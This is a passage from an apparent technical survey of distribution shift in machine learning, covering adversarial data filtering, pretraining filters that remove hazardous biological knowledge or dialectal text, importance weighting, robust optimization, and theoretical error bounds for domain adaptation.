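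AFLite has a milder form of this problem. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered the test examples of four datasets with each of 18 language models. Models did much worse on examples filtered with the same underlying model. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. On MultiNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The filtered scores were so close together that a few questions could change the ranking.

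The filtered tests also contained a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed. Such disagreement makes a single "correct" answer a poor basis for comparing models, though it does not prove that the label is wrong.

### Examples written to fool a model

Dataset builders can also ask people to write hard examples instead of removing easy ones. In adversarial data collection, writers see a model's answers as they work and try to make it fail. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this method by randomly assigning 741 workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for each question that fooled a model or with no model involved.

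Training on the adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa gained between 6 and 9 percentage points on three of them when it trained on questions that had fooled BERT. But on 9 of 12 other question-answering datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, by more than 10 points on 6 of them. On biomedical questions, for example, it gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

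This may be because the adversarial data underrepresented a kind of question that is common elsewhere. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", but only 50 of those that fooled BERT did. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked for them less often.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, replied that one round of collection is too few. They collected adversarial examples over 20 rounds for a sentence-pair task like SNLI's, retraining the model after each round on everything collected so far. Once the model has learned to handle one kind of trick, writers have to find another, so the data should gradually cover more of the task. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer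 errors on a test that experts had written without trying to fool a model than one trained on ordinary data did. Collecting examples against a model that never changed gave a smaller improvement.

This answers only part of the objection, because all the training and test examples concerned the same ten paragraphs, which the researchers chose so that the model would improve quickly. The experiment does not show whether the benefit would carry over to new paragraphs, and covering a whole language this way would take far more rounds and writers.

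### Removing hazardous knowledge

Some developers filter training text to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject. They want the model to do badly on the part of Q that consists of questions from people who might misuse the answers. Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, because retraining easily undoes most safeguards added later.

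In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to another model for review. It removed only 5.0% of all documents in that stage, so the reviewing model judged nearly half of the flagged documents harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

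Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, and the researchers had trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that never presented the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

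The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. This is still a modest amount of retraining in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good text on the subject may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

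Filtering does not prevent a model from using information that it receives later. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant passage. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that both retrained the model and supplied passages in the prompt.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on any particular fact. This fits the earlier finding that traits can survive filters that check only content. Filtering would probably also be less effective against a broad skill such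 as hacking, because hacking relies on general programming ability, which a model can learn from the remaining text.

### What quality filters remove by accident

Most filters for language-model training data are meant to discard spam, gibberish and badly written pages. Developers often define quality by resemblance to a reference collection. One common method scores each document by how poorly a small language model predicts its text, and discards the documents with the worst scores. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this method keeps text that resembles the small model's training data, and tends to discard text in minority dialects and in languages with little available text. The review also cites a finding that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

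*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured this for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Of 16 automatic filters, 13 were more likely to remove texts in this variety than texts in the English associated with white Americans. The study also compared versions of C4, a widely used collection of web text, made with and without a list of banned words. The list removed about 8% of documents overall but 37% of those that a classifier identified as African American Language. By the formula above, this raises the density ratio for such documents by a factor of about 1.5.

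These counts are rough, because native speakers who checked a sample found recognizable features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts. The list of banned words also removed many texts that the checkers considered offensive or stereotyped, as intended. The source of the text may matter more than the filter, since most of the filters were relatively likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation, but such transcripts are rare on the web.

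Filters can also change a dataset's mix of subjects. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), the three largest subject categories make up 48.2% of a sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, at the expense of law, business and entertainment. A benchmark may not reveal such losses if it favours the same kind of material as the filter. *FineVision* (2025) cites a study in which keeping only images with English captions improved scores on tests centred on Western countries but made the model worse at understanding other cultures and at serving underrepresented social groups.

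Whether these losses are necessary depends partly on the size of the model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text, after many passes through it. The test measured how well the models predicted cleaner text, including FineWeb-Edu, so it did not favour the unfiltered data. Larger models also benefited from extra documents with the words in random order, probably because they could learn which words occur together without confusing these documents with normal text.

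For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text might become the best choice only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 40 million times what it takes to train one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. With less computation, filtering can be worthwhile even when text is scarce. In experiments on German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection beat a single pass over a larger one. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using filters to remove bad text from a large collection rather than to pick out a small set of the best, because small sets lack diversity.

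## Reweighting the training sample to match the target

If some kinds of input are rarer in the training data than in use, a developer can give those examples more weight in training. Importance weighting does this by multiplying the loss on each training example by its density ratio w(x). The loss measures how bad a prediction is. It can be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, or the squared difference between the prediction and the truth.

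### Why weighting works and what it costs

Let ℓ(x) be a model's average loss on the input x. Under covariate shift, ℓ(x) is the same in training and in use, because the labels follow the same rule. Then

average loss under Q = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x) = average of w(x) ℓ(x) under P

The middle step divides by p(x), so it works only if P covers the support of Q. If it does, the weighted average loss of any fixed model on a sample from P is an unbiased estimate of that model's loss under Q, and this requires no labelled inputs from Q. Weighted training picks the model with the lowest weighted average loss.

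In the scanner example, each of the 200 portable scans counts 20 times and each of the 9,800 fixed-machine scans counts 0.61 times. The portable scans now carry 40% of the total weight, which matches the new hospital. But there are still only 200 of them, and anything unusual about those 200 also counts 20 times. The effective sample size measures this cost:

effective sample size = n / (average of w² under P)

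The formula compares variances. If the loss is equally variable for all inputs, weighting multiplies the variance of the average by the mean squared weight, which here is 0.02 × 20² + 0.98 × 0.61², or about 8.4. The 10,000 scans then carry about as much information as 1,200 scans from the new hospital. The real figure can be lower, and is only about 460 for estimating the model's error rate there, because most of the mistakes are on the heavily weighted portable scans.

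The mean squared weight also appears in the main theoretical guarantee, from Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. Suppose the hypothesis class contains N rules, the largest weight is M, and the developer knows w exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in the class satisfies

err_Q(h) ≤ weighted error of h on the sample + 2ML/(3n) + √(2 E[w²] L/n)

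where L = log N + log(1/δ) and E[w²] is the mean squared weight. In large samples the last term is the bigger one, and it depends on the data only through the effective sample size. For a single model and 10,000 fresh scans, the two terms add up to 7.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 2.5 points if there were no shift. For a class of a million rules, they add up to 19 points, compared with 6.

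A better proof could not remove the dependence on E[w²]. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri also show that if the class contains a rule that is always wrong, the weighted error of some rule is off by at least √((E[w²] − 1)/(4n)) with a fixed positive probability.

### When a few examples dominate

The weight w often has no upper limit, but a guarantee is still possible if E[w²] is finite. The error bound then shrinks more slowly, like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). For two normal distributions, E[w²] is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than 71% of the target's. In an experiment by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, weighting worked well when this ratio was 75%, but at 30% the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples.

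An extreme case shows what goes wrong. Suppose the training and test inputs both have mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in training and 10 in testing. A training example at 0 gets a weight of 0.1, and one at 4 gets a weight of about 275. A sample of 10,000 often contains an example or two near 4, and each counts as much as 2,750 examples near 0. About 69% of test inputs lie more than 4 away from 0, where there are almost no training examples to weight.

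The problem grows quickly with the number of features. If a normally distributed feature shifts by one standard deviation, E[w²] is about 2.7, which is harmless. If ten independent features each shift by that much, E[w²] is the tenth power of that, about 22,000, and 10,000 examples have an effective sample size below one.

Developers often respond by capping the largest weights, which lowers the variance but introduces bias. In the experiment with the 75% ratio, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Sorting the examples by weight into groups and giving each example its group's average weight worked better. Using one group is ordinary training and using one example per group is full weighting, so the developer can choose the number of groups by cross-validation, testing each choice on held-out parts of the data.

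### Estimating the weights

A developer usually has to estimate w from unlabelled inputs. If the inputs fall into a few groups, this is a simple matter of counting. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, consider a labelled sample drawn from a larger unlabelled pool. If 50 of the 1,000 inputs in a group have labels, the estimated probability of selection is 5%, and each of those 50 gets a weight proportional to 1/0.05.

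For more complex inputs, a common method is to train a classifier to separate training inputs from test inputs. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives x a probability c(x) of being a test input, then

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With 10,000 scans from each source, 200 portable scans come from the training set and 4,000 from the new hospital. The correct probability that a portable scan came from the new hospital is 4,000/4,200, or 95.2%, which gives a weight of 20. The classifier has to be well calibrated, since a probability of 97% would give a weight of 32.

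Kernel mean matching, the method that Huang and colleagues tested on tumour records, weights the training inputs so that their average features equal those of the test inputs, without estimating probabilities. If machine type were the only feature, the weights would have to raise the share of portable machines from 2% to 40%. In practice the features come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With a suitable kernel, the method matches the whole distribution, not just simple averages.

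For deep networks, some recent methods update the weights on training examples by solving a matching problem for every mini-batch, the small set of examples used in one training step. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes a lot of computation and presents a faster version, which starts from the previous weights and makes only a few small adjustments each time.

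Errors in the weights affect the trained model. Cortes and colleagues proved a limit on this effect for kernel methods that penalize complicated functions, such as support vector machines. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the change in test error is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, divided by the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty makes the model less sensitive to these errors but also makes it fit the data less closely.

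### Doubly robust correction

Doubly robust methods combine the weights with a pilot model, a preliminary model f₀ that predicts the label from the input. To estimate the average label under Q, they compute

average of f₀(x) over the test inputs + weighted average of y − f₀(x) over the training examples

The second term uses the labelled data to correct the pilot model's mistakes. It averages zero if the pilot model is right, whatever the weights are, and it removes the pilot model's bias exactly if the weights are right. When both are wrong, the remaining bias is the average under P of (error in the weight) × (error in the pilot model), which is much smaller than either error when both are small.

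In the earlier example, a faint shadow means disease on 10% of fixed-machine scans and 50% of portable ones, so the true rate at the new hospital is 26%. Suppose the pilot model predicts 40% for portable scans, and the estimated weights give portable scans 32% of the total weight instead of the correct 40%. The pilot model alone gives 22%, and weighting alone gives 22.8%. The combined estimate is 22% plus 0.32 times the pilot model's 10-point shortfall on portable scans, or 25.2%.

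Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, gave the first finite-sample guarantee for training a model in this way. The model's extra squared error under Q is at most four times the product of the two root mean square errors, plus terms that shrink as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow. The bound holds however the developer obtained the weights and the pilot model, but it assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true regression function (the average label for each input) and that the labels, predictions and estimated weights are bounded.

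Two other recent results deal with very large or unbounded weights. *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm for Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates averages of an unknown function (or of its powers) under Q. The method fits the function on half of the data and corrects the estimate with weighted errors on the other half. If no weight exceeds B, the smallest error that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to B, and this method nearly achieves it. If the weights are unknown and possibly unbounded, the method caps them at a level T. The loss of accuracy then depends on how rare large weights are. If the probability of a weight above T falls like 1/T, an error rate of r becomes roughly √r, so 1% becomes 10%. If it falls like 1/T⁴, 1% becomes about 2.5%. These figures leave out constant factors and the error from having a limited number of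 unlabelled test inputs.

Liu and colleagues estimate an unbounded ratio by way of a bounded one. They compare Q with a mixture of P and Q instead of with P alone. For an equal mixture, the relative ratio is

φ = w / (0.5w + 0.5)

which never exceeds 2. They estimate φ with a kernel method, cap it slightly below its maximum, and convert it back to w. The cap matters because the conversion magnifies errors near the maximum. For example, φ = 1.90 corresponds to w = 19, but φ = 1.95 corresponds to w = 39. The resulting regression is close to the best possible if φ is smooth, some moment of w above the second is finite, and there are enough unlabelled inputs. An unbounded ratio need not be a severe shift. In one of their examples, P is uniform between 0 and 1 and w(x) = −log x, which grows without limit near 0, yet E[w²] is only 2.

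### When weighting is unnecessary

Weighting matters most for misspecified models. In the earlier example of fitting a straight line to y = x², suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 3 and the test inputs lie between 2 and 3. The best line for the training data has a root mean square error of 0.67 on the test inputs. Weighting keeps only the training examples between 2 and 3 and reduces the error to 0.075. If the model class contained parabolas, weighting would only discard two-thirds of the useful data.

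Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turned this into a general theorem. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. If the class contains the true rule and the sample is large enough, then under some regularity conditions, ordinary maximum likelihood on data from P is as good under Q as any other method, up to a constant factor. It needs no data from Q and no limit on w. Its extra loss under Q is roughly proportional to

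Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) / n

I_P is the Fisher information, a matrix measuring how precisely inputs from P determine the parameters. I_Q is the same matrix for Q, and measures how much errors in the parameters matter on the test inputs. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

In linear regression with d independent standard normal features, the trace is d without a shift and d + s² if the mean of the inputs moves by distance s. If ten features each shift by one standard deviation, the trace rises from 10 to 20, which increases the error as much as losing half the sample. With the same shift, importance weighting leaves an effective sample size below one. Maximum likelihood does much better because it extrapolates from the fitted line, but the extrapolation is only as accurate as the assumption that the rule is linear.

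For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues prove that ordinary maximum likelihood can fail to converge to the best rule in the class, while the weighted version converges to it if the weights are bounded. They also argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. However, the theorem assumes that the training data determine the parameters, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that neural networks with the same accuracy on P can behave very differently on Q.

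Even a correct model can need weighted training if the model class is very flexible. Ge and colleagues cite a proof that unweighted training is not optimal for some kernel methods, which have no fixed number of parameters.

### Networks that fit every training example

A straight line cannot fit every point on a parabola, so the weights determine where it makes its mistakes. A large neural network can often fit all of its training examples, which leaves no such trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still matter. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this number no longer had any clear relation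 to the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed.

The weights in this experiment depended on the class, as in a correction for label shift, but the explanation also applies to weights that depend on the input. Networks usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Once an example has a large margin m (the lead of the correct class over the other), its loss is approximately exp(−m). A weight of 20 changes this to

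20 × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − 3))

since log 20 is about 3. The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 3. A network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing all the margins, and 3 eventually becomes negligible. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of this. In the linear case, training converges to the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the weights.

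This explanation suggests keeping the margins from growing. A penalty on large parameters does this, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the effect of the weights. But the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights matter, and there is no obvious rule for setting it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the margins and did not help. Discarding examples of one class did change the predictions, so subsampling may be an alternative when there is plenty of data.

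Stopping early also works. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on 100 examples each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but took until about step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at about the same rate, and its progress was balanced by step 70. In their simplified model, weighting changes the speed of learning but not the final result. The fading of weighting's effect may therefore matter less for fine-tuning, which is usually short. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the effect took over 100 passes through the data to disappear in the language model BERT, which developers typically fine-tune for three or four.

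Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, changed the loss instead. If the loss falls like 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight of 20 acts like dividing the margin by 20, which matters however large the margin is. In networks that fit all their training data, this loss gave up to 9% better test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy. However, the best weights were not the density ratios. In the theoretical analysis, one class was τ times as common as the other in training, the two were equally common in testing, and the right weight for the rare class was about τ³ instead of τ. With such weights, the weighted loss is not an unbiased estimate of the loss under Q, so the developer has to tune the exponent.

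### Training for the worst case

Importance weighting requires a known Q, or at least a sample of its inputs. Distributionally robust optimization instead starts with a set of possible test distributions and minimizes the highest loss that any of them would produce:

minimize over models: the maximum, over all Q in the set, of the average loss under Q

One choice is a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance of P. This covers many shifts, but some of them are implausible. In the scanner example, the model is wrong on 1.58% of inputs under P. If the ball contains every distribution with density ratios to P of up to 64, one of them consists entirely of scans the model gets wrong, so the worst-case error is 100%. Training against such a ball can produce an overly cautious model that does poorly on realistic inputs.

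*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses a smaller set of distributions, made up of only mixtures of known groups in the training data. The worst mixture always consists of a single group, so training minimizes the loss on the worst group. For the scanner model, that loss is the 30% error on portable scans. Lowering it protects against any mix of the two machines, including one chosen by an adversary.

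The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high losses and then updates the model with them. This adds less than 5% to the training time. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some set of fixed weights would give the same model, but for neural networks there may be no such weights.

Sagawa and colleagues tested three tasks in which a shortcut works for most training examples. Waterbirds involves telling water birds from land birds. Most water birds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show them on land. CelebA involves recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" suggest that two sentences contradict each other.

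Models trained until they fit all the data gained little from the new objective on two of the tasks. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with either objective. A model with almost no loss on any training example also has almost no loss on the worst group, so the new objective has almost nothing left to reduce. The remaining errors come from poor generalization within the small groups. The new objective worked much better with a strong penalty on large parameters or early stopping.

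The table compares the best version of each method. "Upweighted" means that all groups counted equally in training.

| Data | Average accuracy: ordinary | Upweighted | Worst-case | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary | Upweighted | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

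Worst-case training raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Upweighting achieved most of that gain on the two image tasks but none of it on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of others.

Part of the gain on Waterbirds came from an adjustment for group size. Small groups are easier to memorize, so their training loss is a poor predictor of their test loss. The adjustment adds to each group's loss a constant divided by the square root of the group's size, which makes the algorithm give small groups more weight. With a strong penalty on large parameters, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

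The method requires a group label for every training example, so it works only if someone suspects the shortcut in advance, as with balancing the pneumonia rates between hospitals. The groups must be present in the training data, though supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that they need not be exactly right.

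## Error bounds and impossibility results when every input must be answered

A developer who has neither reliable weights nor group labels may still want to know how far a model's error could rise from P to Q. Researchers have proved upper limits on this rise, and also that some common assumptions are too weak for any learner to guarantee low error on Q. In all of these results, the model must answer every input, however unfamiliar.

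### The crudest bound

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all sets of inputs B, of |Q(B) − P(B)|

Now let B be the set of inputs that a model h gets wrong. Under covariate shift this set is the same in training and in use, so the model's error is P(B) under P and Q(B) under Q. Therefore

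err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + TV(P, Q)

In the scanner example, P and Q differ most on the set of portable scans, which have a probability of 2% under P and 40% under Q. The distance is therefore 38%, and the bound is 1.58% + 38%, or about 39.6%, while the true error is 12.6%. The bound is exact for some models. A model that got every portable scan wrong and every other scan right would have an error of 2% under P and 40% under Q.

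Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out two weaknesses of this kind of bound. One is that total variation counts differences on every set of inputs, including sets that have nothing to do with the model's mistakes. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a network correctly identified which of two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. The total variation distance between the two hospitals' X-rays is therefore close to 100%, so the bound does not rule out a model that fails on every image from the second hospital.

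The other weakness is that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of 10,000 photographs, one from P and one from Q, will usually have no photograph in common even if P and Q are identical.

### The divergence bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues therefore consider only the sets of inputs on which two rules in the hypothesis class H disagree. Their measure, the HΔH-divergence, is

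d(P, Q) = 2 × the maximum, over all h and h′ in H, of |Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

They also define λ as the joint error of the best single rule h*, which is the rule in H with the lowest total error on the two distributions:

λ = err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*)

For every rule h in the class, the bound is then

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The proof compares h with h* instead of with the unknown true rule.

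1. If h gets an input wrong, then either h* gets it wrong too or the two rules disagree. So err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Pr_Q[h ≠ h*].
2. By the definition of the divergence, the two rules disagree at most ½ d(P, Q) more often under Q than under P.
3. If h and h* disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. So Pr_P[h ≠ h*] ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* forming λ.

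In the scanner example, suppose that any two rules disagree on portable scans at a rate within 50 percentage points of their rate on fixed-machine scans. The share of portable scans rises by 38 points, so half the divergence is at most 0.38 × 50%, or 19%. Suppose also that the best single rule is wrong on 1% of fixed-machine scans and 5% of portable ones. Its error is 1.08% under P and 2.6% under Q, which add up to a λ of 3.68%. The bound is 1.58% + 19% + 3.68%, or about 24.3%.

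A larger class could contain two rules that agree on every fixed-machine scan and disagree on every portable one. Half the divergence would then be 38%, and with the same λ the bound would be 43.3%, which is worse than the crude bound. Enlarging the class can reduce λ because it adds candidates for the best rule, but it can also increase the divergence because it adds pairs of rules that might disagree.

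### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

The developer can estimate the divergence without labels, by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. For the best such classifier,

½ d(P, Q) = 1 − (share of P assigned to Q + share of Q assigned to P)

If the classifier assigns every portable scan to Q and every other scan to P, it is wrong on 2% of P and 60% of Q. Subtracting both error rates from 100% gives 38%. To match the definition of the divergence, the classifier must separate P from Q using a set on which two rules in H disagree.

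The estimate can require a lot of data, because the theorem adds an allowance for sampling error that grows with the VC dimension of the class. For a VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, the allowance is 57 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 7 points with a million. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound is of little use as a numerical guarantee for them.

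The divergence is also hard to compute. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that finding the best classifier is intractable for most reasonable classes, so in practice they approximate it. An approximate search can miss the set on which P and Q differ most, which makes the divergence look smaller than it is. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) first proved that computing this kind of distance is hard in general, in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the computation takes exponential time even for linear rules.

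Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the trained rule only with rules that could plausibly be the true one, instead of comparing all pairs of rules. This is fast for some classes of rules and training distributions. For example, if the training inputs are normally distributed and a few planes bound the positive region, it is enough to check whether unusually many test inputs fall near the trained rule's boundary.

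No such method exists for λ, because computing it requires labels from Q. Under covariate shift, λ is zero if the class contains the true rule. If the class is misspecified, λ can be anything from 0 to 100%, and unlabelled inputs do not narrow that range.

### Discrepancy distance

The HΔH-divergence applies only to classification. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended it to regression and other problems with the discrepancy distance, which replaces the rate of disagreement between two rules with their average loss relative to each other. In classification, the discrepancy distance equals half the HΔH-divergence. In the earlier example of fitting straight lines, it measures the risk of extrapolating. Two lines that cross at x = 0.5 have a mean squared difference 49 times as large between 2 and 3 as between 0 and 1, so data from the first interval may not reveal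 a difference that is large on the second.

Mansour and colleagues also proved a bound that is often tighter than that of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that the best rule is wrong 10% of the time under both P and Q, and the learner finds this rule. The older bound is then 30% plus the discrepancy, because the rule's error appears in it three times. The newer bound is 10% plus the discrepancy, but it still contains terms that depend on the labels under Q.

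### Why covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough

The divergence bound guarantees a low error on Q if the error on P, the divergence and λ are all small. Its proof does not assume covariate shift. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that adding this assumption does not make any of these conditions unnecessary, even if the algorithm also uses the unlabelled test inputs.

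Their construction, with slightly simplified numbers, uses positions 1 to 1,000 on a line as inputs. Training inputs come only from the 500 odd positions and test inputs only from the 500 even ones, all equally likely. Every training input is labelled 0. The test inputs are all labelled 1 in case A and 0 in case B.

```
Position:              1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  ...
Training label:        0     0     0     0
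Test label, case A:       1     1     1     1
Test label, case B:       0     0     0     0
```

The class consists of threshold rules, which label every position below some point 1 and the rest 0. Two such rules disagree on the stretch between their thresholds. The numbers of odd and even positions in any stretch differ by at most one, so half the divergence is only 1/500, or 0.2%. Covariate shift holds in both cases because each position has one fixed label.

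The learner receives the same data in both cases, with odd positions labelled 0 and even positions unlabelled. Its error rates on test inputs in the two cases add up to 100%, so a rule that is wrong on 30% of them in case A is wrong on 70% in case B. The error rate is therefore at least 50% in one of the cases, whatever the algorithm and however large the samples.

The cases differ in λ. In case B, the rule that labels everything 0 is always right, so λ is zero. In case A, a threshold that gets the first k test positions right gets the first k training positions wrong, so every threshold has a total error of at least 100%. The example therefore also proves that unlabelled data cannot reveal λ. A similar construction works for any class with a finite VC dimension if there are infinitely many possible inputs.

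P and Q have no inputs in common in this example, but the argument hardly changes if each even position has a tiny probability under P, as long as the training sample is unlikely to contain any of them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that real data are often like this. If there are far more possible inputs than examples, the training and test samples rarely share an input, so almost any pattern of labels in the two samples is consistent with covariate shift.

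### Why covariate shift and a small λ are not enough

For the other theorem, suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their label is 1 up to 0.97, 0 between 0.97 and 0.99, and 1 above 0.99. All test inputs lie above 0.99, where they alternate with the training inputs as before. Half the divergence is about 99%, because the range above 0.99 contains all the test inputs but only 1% of the training inputs.

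Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.97, which misclassifies only the top 1% of training inputs. Weighted training uses only the inputs above 0.99, so it labels everything 1.

| | Test inputs have label 1 | Test inputs have label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 2% | 1% |
| Test error, ordinary training | 100% | 0% |
| Test error, weighted training | 0% | 100% |

The learner again receives the same data in both cases, so it can't determine whether to use the weights. This does not contradict the guarantee for importance weighting, which requires P to have support wherever Q does. The weights here only match the shares of P and Q in each interval, much like a method by Mansour and colleagues that chooses weights to minimize the discrepancy.

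### How many examples it can take

The number of samples required can be enormous even with full support and small density ratios. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) gives a seemingly easy example. The class has only two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is right for every input from Q. No density ratio exceeds 2, and the divergence is zero. A single labelled input from Q would show which rule is right.

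Without such a label, a learner that is to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs a total of at least

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible inputs)

training and test inputs. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, with ε and δ both 10%, this comes to about 870 trillion.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose P is uniform over all images, half of which have the label 1 in no discernible pattern, and Q is uniform over the images with one of the two labels. The learner has to see the same image in both samples to find out which label. As in the birthday problem, this becomes likely once the samples are about as large as the square root of the number of images. A learner given the exact density ratios would know the label immediately, since the ratios are 2 for images with that label and 0 for the others, but it has to estimate them from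 the same samples.

Assuming that similar inputs have the same label helps, but the number of examples a learner needs can still grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each input has 20 features between 0 and 1, and inputs with opposite labels are always at least 1/9 apart. By Ben-David and Urner's bound, a learner can then need about 7.7 billion examples for the same guarantee.

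### When unlabelled test inputs help

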